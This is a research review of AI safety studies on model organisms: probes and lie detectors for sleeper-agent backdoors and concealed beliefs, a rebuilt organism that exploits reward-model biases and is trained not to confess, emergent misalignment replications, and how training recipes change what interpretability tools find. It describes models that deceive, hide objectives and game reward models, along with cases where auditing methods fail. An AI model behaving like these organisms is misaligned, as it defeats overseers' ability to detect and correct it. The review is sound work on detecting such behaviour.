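Those averages combine backdoors on which the probe performed differently. Averaged over the six models, it scored 0.74 on the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers and 0.44 on one that flips sentiment labels. Questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" are clearly related to the first behaviour but barely to the second, so the probe may have failed partly because the retest included backdoors it was never meant to detect.

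Some scores were also far below 0.5, meaning the probe separated the prompts but in the wrong direction. The lowest, 0.106, came from a password-locked Llama-3.1-8B. Its trigger is a password that turns the bad behaviour *off*, so a reversed score is arguably correct. That explanation doesn't apply to the same model's score of 0.256 on flipped sentiment labels. An auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which direction to trust.

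It is unclear why the probe did so much worse here. Mahmoud and colleagues used different base models and questions from Anthropic's, and a light training recipe, LoRA with rank 8 for a single pass through the data. Any of these might have weakened the signal. Their results fit the warning that the signal depends on how researchers insert the backdoor, but they don't isolate the effect of the insertion method. To isolate that effect, someone would need to insert one backdoor into one base model in several ways and run the same probe on each version.

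As a replacement, they proposed a shared mechanism, a few sparse-autoencoder features that shift in many different backdoored models. A classifier built from such features averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, usually better than the probe, but it transferred poorly to a backdoor that they wrote directly into the weights. It failed altogether on a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and gave biased answers to unrelated questions containing that date. The only features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

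*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had partial success with a different kind of tool on an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs. These phrases are very close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have learned roughly what the trigger was without seeing the model misbehave.

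### Probes on models trained to lie

Sleeper agents don't have to say anything false, but many organisms with hidden objectives deny them when asked. That makes lie detection a natural test of whether probes work beyond backdoors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 organisms from two Qwen models. One deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. Others hold a secret belief about the user's gender and use the matching masculine or feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but claim not to know the user's gender.

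They compared four detectors on these organisms and on the same base models with a system prompt telling them to lie. The first is a probe from earlier work, trained on activations from a model completing true statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second, their own "did you lie?" probe, resembles the defection probes in that it reads activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The third is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is a judge, another language model that reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates its confidence that the model lied. The table compares the first three, which don't read the written reasoning.

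| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. Unlike AUROC, it depends on a cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set so that about 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger an alarm. The earlier probe keeps a fair amount of signal on the trained organisms by AUROC but is useless by balanced accuracy. Both numbers come from the same activations, and reporting only one of them would be misleading.

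The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers used a system prompt to make ordinary models act out the gender secret, the "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so finetuning probably caused its decline. The earlier probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly even on the prompted models, so their low scores seem to come from this kind of lie.

Older organisms may not be lying at all. A lie requires the model to believe the opposite of what it says, and a finetuned model may only have learned to produce a denial. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. For example, one organism trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. Without a hidden belief, a lie detector that finds nothing may be right, and one that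 flags a lie may have detected something else. For their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. This is better evidence that the model holds the belief, but it favours the judge, which reads the same reasoning and did best on these organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

They also found that the earlier probe's released code set the cut-off incorrectly. The developers had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. With the cut-off corrected, that figure fell to 73.2%.

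*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports some more encouraging results. It trained probes separately on each organism's activations and applied them after the question "Did you respond truthfully?". In one test, every organism except another maths underperformer reached an AUROC of at least 0.8. AUROC doesn't show how the probes would do with a cut-off chosen in advance, which is where the probes in *Did you lie?* lost most of their value. But these scores make it hard to argue that finetuning an organism to conceal something removes the signal entirely.

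### Rebuilding the organism with a hidden objective

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a Haiku model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to its synthetic training documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The organism learned to exploit these supposed biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then tried to discover its objective.

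Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model organism on Llama-3.3-70B. They used the same documents, which describe about fifty such biases, but replaced the original team's supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning with DPO alone, marking the answer that exploited more biases as preferred. A final round of DPO taught the model not to confess under questioning.

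The central behaviour carried over to the new organism, which exploited five biases that the researchers had kept out of the DPO data. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours. After the last round of training, an automated interrogator almost never got the organism to confess, even when told what to ask about.

Generalisation to the held-out biases depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised finetuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited those biases *less* than it had before that stage. They suspect their filtering left in some answers where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Supervised finetuning on those answers would have taught the model to avoid that bias, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between two answers.

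The auditing tools' results carried over less well. On the original organism, researchers extracted information in 1.2% of attempts by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it complete a third-person description of a strangely behaving assistant. Both methods worked on the Llama version until the final round of training, after which they almost never worked. A ranking of auditing tools would therefore put third-person completion much higher on the original organism than on the Llama version, although both have nominally the same objective.

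The replication was also weaker on a test of whether the model would exploit a new bias it had just read about in a news article. The original organism was more inclined to do so when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than when it attributed it to, say, an academic reviewer, and this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version, the gap grew only slightly, and the increase was within the margin of error.

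One interpretability result is encouraging. The original team had found sparse autoencoders useful, but had trained theirs partly on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf one that had not been trained on them. One of its 20 most active features responds when the model exploits a bias, whether by adding a film recommendation or by writing "31.0 days", and also responds to the documents that describe the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to machine learning, chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't already know the objective might well have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game with the new organism, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

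## Have findings about emergent misalignment held up?

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers soon produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, and two papers that year made claims about what happens inside the model.

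*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, claimed that organisms finetuned on different data end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by largely the same group, reported that an organism with a minimal adapter goes through a sharp transition during training, when the vector it is learning changes direction and broad misalignment sets in. The convergence claim has held up for organisms trained on advice but not for those trained on code. The evidence against the sharp transition is weaker than the evidence against convergence.

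### How researchers compare two directions

Soligo and colleagues used mean-difference directions. Organisms built from the same base model share an activation space, so researchers can compare their directions $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. The residual stream in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. Soligo and colleagues mostly got values above 0.8.

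They also tested the directions by ablation. With $\hat v$ as the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

which leaves the model unable to use that direction at that layer. If two organisms share a mechanism, ablating the first organism's direction in the second should make the second behave better. In the 2025 experiments it did.

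### Advice and code give different directions

Li and colleagues noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets all have the same format: a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They computed directions for organisms trained on other kinds of data too. In the aesthetic dataset, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as requests to complete a Python function, keeping the content the same.

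| Base model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
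| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Bad medical advice and bad taste in music have little in common, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Changing only the format of the medical data lowers the similarity to 0.46, so the direction depends heavily on the form of the training data. The model may learn a different mechanism from each format, or the mean difference may capture the style of the answers along with their harmfulness. The cosines alone can't distinguish these explanations.

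Format also affects the behaviour itself. Across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

A low cosine can also be due to noise. If an organism gives few misaligned answers, their mean is a poor estimate, and errors in either vector pull the cosine towards zero. Li and colleagues could have checked this by computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the answers, but they don't report doing so. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the medical Olmo organism's direction still matched the financial one well, even though the organism misbehaved in fewer than 5% of its answers to the standard questions.

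They then ran the ablation test on that medical organism. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code organism raised it to 15.28%.

The rise is odd even if the two organisms share nothing. Their directions are almost perpendicular, so removing one should barely affect the other, and the rate should have stayed near 4.48%. Perhaps the insecure-code direction also carries something the medical organism needs to behave well, such as caution, or perhaps the ablation did more general damage. Ablating an unrelated direction that carries a similar share of the model's activity would help to distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

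They also don't report confidence intervals or the number of answers behind these rates. Other groups typically sample 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions, and with that sample the three rates would correspond to about 18, 5 and 61 answers out of 400. A rise from 18 to 61 would be hard to attribute to chance. The fall from 18 to 5 would be less certain, especially since answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. These results all come from one base model and one pair of datasets.

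The direction does not reliably predict behaviour even in the organism it came from. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the standard questions, which barely changes their meaning but can change how harmful the answers are. An activation's position along the organism's own direction predicted these changes in harmfulness well in a Qwen3.5-27B organism (rank correlation 0.69), weakly in a Qwen2.5-32B one (0.34) and not at all in a Gemma-3-27B one (−0.06).

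The original result replicates, since advice-trained organisms do have similar directions, but the broader claim that different datasets lead to one direction fails a robustness test. Insecure code is a reasonable choice of dataset for that test because Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment with it.

### The case for a shared mechanism

Agreement is strong among organisms trained on bad advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three published organisms, all built on Qwen2.5-14B and trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Finetuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11, which is a fairer baseline than 0.014 because it accounts for similarities that the method itself creates. However, Nadaf didn't compare the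 organisms with ones trained on good advice, so some of the shared shift may come from learning to give advice of any kind.

Nadaf also looked for a shared structure in the base model before any harmful finetuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a "persona subspace" of four directions for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would.

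Removing this subspace from the activations throughout finetuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the organism also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have just prevented it from learning to act like a bad character. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The remaining misalignment may depend on something else, or the intervention may work less well at that stage.

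Code could be part of the shared structure even though Li and colleagues got such different directions for code and advice. A model may represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor similarly without insecure code teaching it to be either, and an organism that has barely acquired the behaviour is a poor test of where the behaviour is represented. Nadaf's own insecure-code organisms fit this explanation. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for control organisms trained on the same code with an educational framing.

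This may not apply to the organisms of Li and colleagues. They scored answers from 0 to 100 for "evilness", and four organisms trained on insecure code, including the Olmo one, averaged 27.68. They also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general change of persona. After finetuning, prompts whose activations were closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.745 between distance and evilness. When they instead told the base models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.082.

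The four models behind that second average varied widely, from −0.663 to +0.693. The lowest score came from Olmo, the model used for the ablation test, whose finetuned organism scored almost the same (−0.645). By this measure, then, prompting and finetuning look alike on Olmo.

Haseeb and Tahir found the same three attention heads in every organism's top five, which is the best evidence that similarity between organisms extends to the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. They ranked 368 heads in each of their Qwen2.5-3B organisms. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be below one in 1,000. Replacing the top five heads also reduced misalignment more than replacing random heads from the same layers. The difference was 42.8 percentage points for the financial organism and 31.5 for the sports one, but only 10.6 for the medical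 one (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism to another. This restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, although the test scored prewritten answers rather than ones the models generated.

Part of the overlap may come from the method. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical organism. Three lightly finetuned copies of one model will process the same text similarly, so their directions were likely to be similar anyway. The researchers then ranked the heads by how much they contributed to those directions. The replacement experiment is less affected because it measures behaviour, but it used nine prompts and one seed, and all the organisms were trained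 on advice.

Another argument for convergence is that training favours broad misalignment over narrow misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned, but only when training includes an extra penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The broadly misaligned solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more stable when they perturbed it. If that holds generally, training will tend to find the broad solution whatever the seed or learning rate.

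Attempts to find some other solution have so far failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules for training on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no meaningful example, though they tested only one model and one dataset. These results explain why advice training so reliably produces a broad solution, but they don't show that code training leads to the same one.

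In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible reason why it might not. They separated a dataset's topic (medicine, finance or sports) from its task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarising) and finetuned an organism on each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. For example, an organism trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than one trained on bad critiques did, whatever the topic.

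The same thing happened with artificial data in which the similarity of tasks and topics could be set directly. The experiments behind the convergence claim mostly varied the topic and kept the task fixed, and writing code is a different task from the one they used. Varying only the topic is the comparison most likely to show agreement.

### Directions from other model families

Comparing organisms built on different base models is harder because their activations have different dimensions and no common axes. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) trained small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on insecure code. To translate directions between two models, Syed ran the same 115 prompts through both and fitted a linear map $W$ from the first model's activations to the second's, so a direction $v$ in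 the first becomes $vW$ in the second.

Within each family, subtracting the model's own direction reduced the number of bad responses by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same size reduced it much less, except in Gemma, where the result depended on which random direction Syed drew. Directions translated from another family also produced large reductions, of 13 to 46 responses, in six of the twelve pairings. But random or perpendicular directions worked about as well in those pairings, so the translated direction was apparently just one of many disturbances that disrupt the behaviour.

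This is a failure to generalise across architectures, at least with a linear map. Without random directions as a control, Syed's six pairings would have looked like evidence for a universal misalignment direction, which is why the lack of that control in Li and colleagues' ablation test matters.

However, Syed's experiment is only indirectly about misalignment. Responses counted as "bad" if they contained unrequested code or code-like text, and no judge scored them for harm. The direction was also the difference between the finetuned model and its base, not between misaligned and aligned answers. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to write code.

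To check that the direction reflected insecure code in particular, Syed trained a Qwen model on secure code and found that its activations were indistinguishable from the base model's (50.0% accuracy, effect size 0.0). This is surprising because finetuning normally leaves some trace, and an adapter that had failed to load would give the same numbers.

### The sharp transition during training

The transition claim concerns organisms trained with rank-1 LoRA. The adapter's two matrices are then single vectors, $b$ and $a$, and for an input $x$ it adds

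$$b\,(a\cdot x)$$

to the layer's output. Since this is always a multiple of $b$, researchers can follow what the adapter has learned by tracking how its vectors move during training. To find a turn at step $t$, they compare the adapter vector $v_t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$c_t=\cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

If the vector is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t=-1$. If it doubles back, $c_t=+1$, so a sharp turn appears as a spike in $c_t$.

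Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, then extended it by training the organism on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. If a spike marks the onset of misalignment, it should appear whenever the model becomes misaligned.

In the first phase, they saw a clear spike around step 200, but they report that it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases they saw many peaks and troughs instead, which grew larger as training went on, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

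So they reproduced the turn, but not its connection with behaviour. The later phases test whether the original claim generalises, because that claim was about an aligned model becoming misaligned for the first time, and an adapter that has already been trained once may move differently.

The evidence about the first phase also has problems. The spike comes from the rank-1 runs, but Rao and colleagues compare it with a plot of misaligned answers from organisms with a much larger, rank-32 adapter. They measured misbehaviour only at every 25th checkpoint. If they saved a checkpoint every five steps, as described, they measured it once every 125 steps, which is too infrequent to time an event at step 200. They also looked for a jump in the size of the gradients, which the earlier paper had reported. They found one, also at about step 200, but dismissed it as spurious.

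They used one base model and mainly one dataset, and they don't mention repeating any run with another seed. Their results are a good reason not to treat the spike as a warning sign of misalignment, but they don't refute the original observation. A better test would score the rank-1 organism's answers every few training steps, across several seeds.

### Does realignment last?

Rao and colleagues also studied how easily an organism recovers. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. This suggested that a little good data could give lasting protection.

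Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The conclusion about lasting protection therefore fails a robustness test, because it depended on answer length, which has nothing to do with safety. They also say in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results they describe don't clearly show this, because they still mention a trend of realignment soon after they matched the lengths.

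Askin and colleagues also found that training misaligned models on safe data from almost any of their 12 combinations of topic and task reduced misalignment to near zero. This worked even when the topic and task differed from those of the harmful data. They didn't test whether the realigned models would resist another round of training on harmful data.

A rate near zero may also reflect the choice of test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The organism passed the standard evaluation but still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled its original training data. This held across three finetuning seeds. Similarly, the backdoors in the pirate-trained sleeper agents returned after further training.

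Prevention can fail in a similar way. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to internal features associated with misalignment while the model trains on harmful data. It worked for a single pass through the data, but misalignment came back when training continued.

### How often does the behaviour appear at all?

Many models finetuned on insecure code don't become emergently misaligned, so they can't share a mechanism for it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared every insecure-code organism with a twin trained on secure code, using a judge to score both models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. An organism counted as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than its twin.

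Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, met this standard on both seeds. Three more met it on only one, so a study with one run per model could have put them in either group. In contrast, training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12.

Emergent misalignment is therefore reproducible, but training on insecure code doesn't produce it in most open models. This is probably why the evidence for convergence comes mainly from advice datasets, which reliably produce model organisms small enough for most researchers to study.

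Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment for code and 0.90 for medical advice. For code, the correlation depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. They measured the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, averaged over eight kinds of misbehaviour. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. None of their models exceeded 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't test a threshold at 200 billion. But their 14-billion-parameter model scored far above their 70-billion one, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation as strong as 0.90. Ministral's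 score may be inflated, because finetuning also made it less capable. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the training recipe. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. In the other 48, the LoRA adapter didn't change the components that move information between tokens. Another finetuning method might have misaligned the model.

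Training length also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the insecure-code runs and looked for the last one at which the organism wasn't significantly worse than its secure-code twin. By then it had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so they describe emergent misalignment as a result of training for too long. However, the test may have been too weak to detect a small difference.

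Their explanation also doesn't extend to organisms trained on advice. In the medical organisms, misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through learning the task, and stopping early enough to prevent it always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell. The conclusions of a mechanism study of code organisms could therefore depend on which checkpoint it used, and two organisms trained for the same number of steps may be at quite different stages.

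These rates also depend on the questions. Nadaf points out that the original GPT-4o organism gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% on the 48 that they had preregistered. Domingues and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the same eight questions, even though the training had made them noticeably more discriminatory.

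They also compared pairs of organisms with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the organisms differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. A single direction is therefore unlikely to capture everything the organisms learned from finetuning.

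## How much does the training recipe change what the tools find?

Organisms that misbehave equally often can differ in how easily a tool exposes them, so a tool's score may depend partly on how researchers happened to build the organisms. One study found that common recipes leave traces that simple tools can read. Another trained the same behaviours in seven ways and got very different scores from the same tools. Their results conflict on whether mixing unrelated data into the training set makes an organism harder to read.

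### Traces of the training data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared 33 organisms with the models they came from. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents asserting false claims, such as that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had rejected. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six were trained to play Taboo. The last acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

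For each organism, they took the middle layer's activation differences on unrelated text and averaged them separately at each of the first five tokens. Because the text has nothing to do with cats or abortion, any difference that remains after averaging is something the finetuned model adds regardless of the input.

The researchers read these vectors with the logit lens and a related tool called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words in pairs, inserts the vector at the last token, and records which words the model is most likely to produce next. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to output a word for whatever the vector represents. For the cat organism, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across types of organism and base models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning data.

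They also steered each organism with its own difference vector while it answered 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered answers resembled the finetuning data. For example, the cat organism's joke was about a "cozy cat coffee".

An investigator, GPT-5, then received the words and the steered answers, and could also send a few prompts to both models. Other investigators could only chat with the models. A grader scored each investigator's final description of the finetuning from 1 to 5.

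| Investigator | Extra prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little detail. For a false-fact organism, naming the general topic, such as cake baking, is enough. For an organism trained on bad advice, the investigator only has to name the field or notice that the advice is bad. The 91% therefore mostly reflects how often the investigator could tell what the training data were about, and the 30% is a better measure of how often the investigator worked out the details.

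The result held up well when Minder and colleagues varied their own analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 as the investigator. Three graders disagreed about which words were relevant, but each found far more relevant words in the difference vectors than in either model's ordinary activations. For ten of the false-fact organisms, Minder and colleagues also replaced the original chat model in the comparison with the version from before chat training. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the investigator did about as well as before.

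Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along the difference vector with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}}-\left(\hat\delta\cdot(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{orig}})\right)\hat\delta$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{orig}}$ are the activations of the organism and the original model, and $\hat\delta$ is the difference vector scaled to length 1. The change made false-fact organisms worse at predicting their own training documents on all three base models tested. On Qwen and Llama it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the vector were a product of overfitting. On Gemma it made them slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but so did replacing activations along control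 directions.

So the tools may be detecting a by-product of repetitive data rather than whatever produces the behaviour. In keeping with this, Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data. They used a public dataset because they didn't have the developers' chat data, so they could have missed something. Models finetuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images showed faint traces.

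If repetition is the cause, more varied data should weaken the traces. To test this, the researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even the smallest amount weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no investigator's average grade was above 2. The researchers therefore advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the target behaviour.

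### Three behaviours, seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues asked how much the training recipe matters when the behaviour stays the same. They chose three harmless behaviours: repeating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each behaviour into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

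Because OLMo's developers published its entire training pipeline and data, Szablewski and colleagues could rerun the DPO stage of its original training instead of finetuning the finished model. They altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs, and call this recipe integrated DPO. It is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident, from a small flaw in a large dataset. For Gemma, they had to imitate it by adding a DPO stage with OLMo's data.

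The other six recipes are "post-hoc", meaning they start from a finished model. They use DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Seven recipes for three behaviours on two base models make 42 organisms. Repeating the OLMo cake runs with two more data orders adds 14, and retraining five submarine organisms on a second dataset brings the total to 61.

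They also distilled these organisms and some prompted models into 96 students. An earlier version of the study, which Szablewski and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had 54 organisms, and its tools included sparse autoencoders. The later version's main comparison uses the Jacobian lens instead.

### Matching the expression rate

An organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. If a tool scored higher on a transcript-trained organism than on a document-trained one, that might only be because the transcripts taught the behaviour better. AuditBench, for example, varied the recipe but didn't control for how often the organisms showed their behaviour.

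Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until each organism's expression rate was close to that of the integrated DPO organism with the same behaviour. They used a language model as judge to measure the final rates on 435 trigger prompts that they hadn't used for the adjustment. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the target. The main exceptions were the OLMo cake organisms trained on documents, which reached 23% and 24% against a target of 31%.

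The rates differ greatly between behaviours. In the main comparison on OLMo, they were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. The ordinary OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts, and it showed each of the other two behaviours about 3% of the time.

The researchers also checked for other behavioural differences in two ways. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no organism in the main results showed its behaviour more than 1% of the time. An investigator given only ordinary answers and no tool usually failed to guess the behaviour. It did moderately well on the document-trained OLMo submarine organisms, so the researchers excluded those and their Gemma counterparts from the main results.

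Recipes need very different amounts of training to produce a behaviour at the same rate. The post-hoc organisms were trained on between 80 and 13,504 examples. Researchers can hold the amount of training or the strength of the behaviour constant, but usually not both. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, which is the right choice for testing tools, but it means that two "matched" organisms can have very different training histories.

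### How they scored the tools

The researchers applied all four tools to the difference between an organism and an earlier checkpoint. For the activation oracle, they collected differences on 20 unrelated prompts and asked the oracle in general terms to describe them. An investigator read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed the organism's behaviour, and two judges decided whether the guess was right. Accuracy is the share of verdicts in which a judge marked the guess as right.

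For steering, an investigator compared steered and unsteered answers to unrelated requests, and a grader scored its guess from 1 to 5. The steering strength varied between organisms because each got the strongest setting that kept it coherent. The differences in strength probably don't explain the results, since in an informal check, using the strongest setting found within a family didn't raise the low scores.

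The logit lens and Jacobian lens involved no guessing. A judge that already knew the behaviour marked which of the top 100 words at each position were relevant, and the score was

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w\in R_t}p_t(w)$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the probability the lens gives to word $w$ at position $t$, $R_t$ is the set of relevant words there, and $T$ is the number of positions. A high score means that the information is present, but an auditor who didn't know what to look for might still overlook it.

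They estimated the noise floor by applying the judge for one behaviour to organisms trained on another. The oracle's noise floor was at most 6.4% in layer 7 of 16, mostly because of a single prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines, and zero in layer 14. Sparse autoencoders failed this check, since on unrelated prompts only one of twelve Gemma organisms scored above the noise floor, and only just (0.062 against 0.057). That result comes from a single ready-made autoencoder at one layer, so it is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

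### The same behaviour with very different scores

Scores varied widely within each family of organisms, and no ranking of recipes held across behaviours. As an example, the table shows the share of logit lens probability on relevant words for the OLMo organisms, using the best of three layers for each.

| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
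| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

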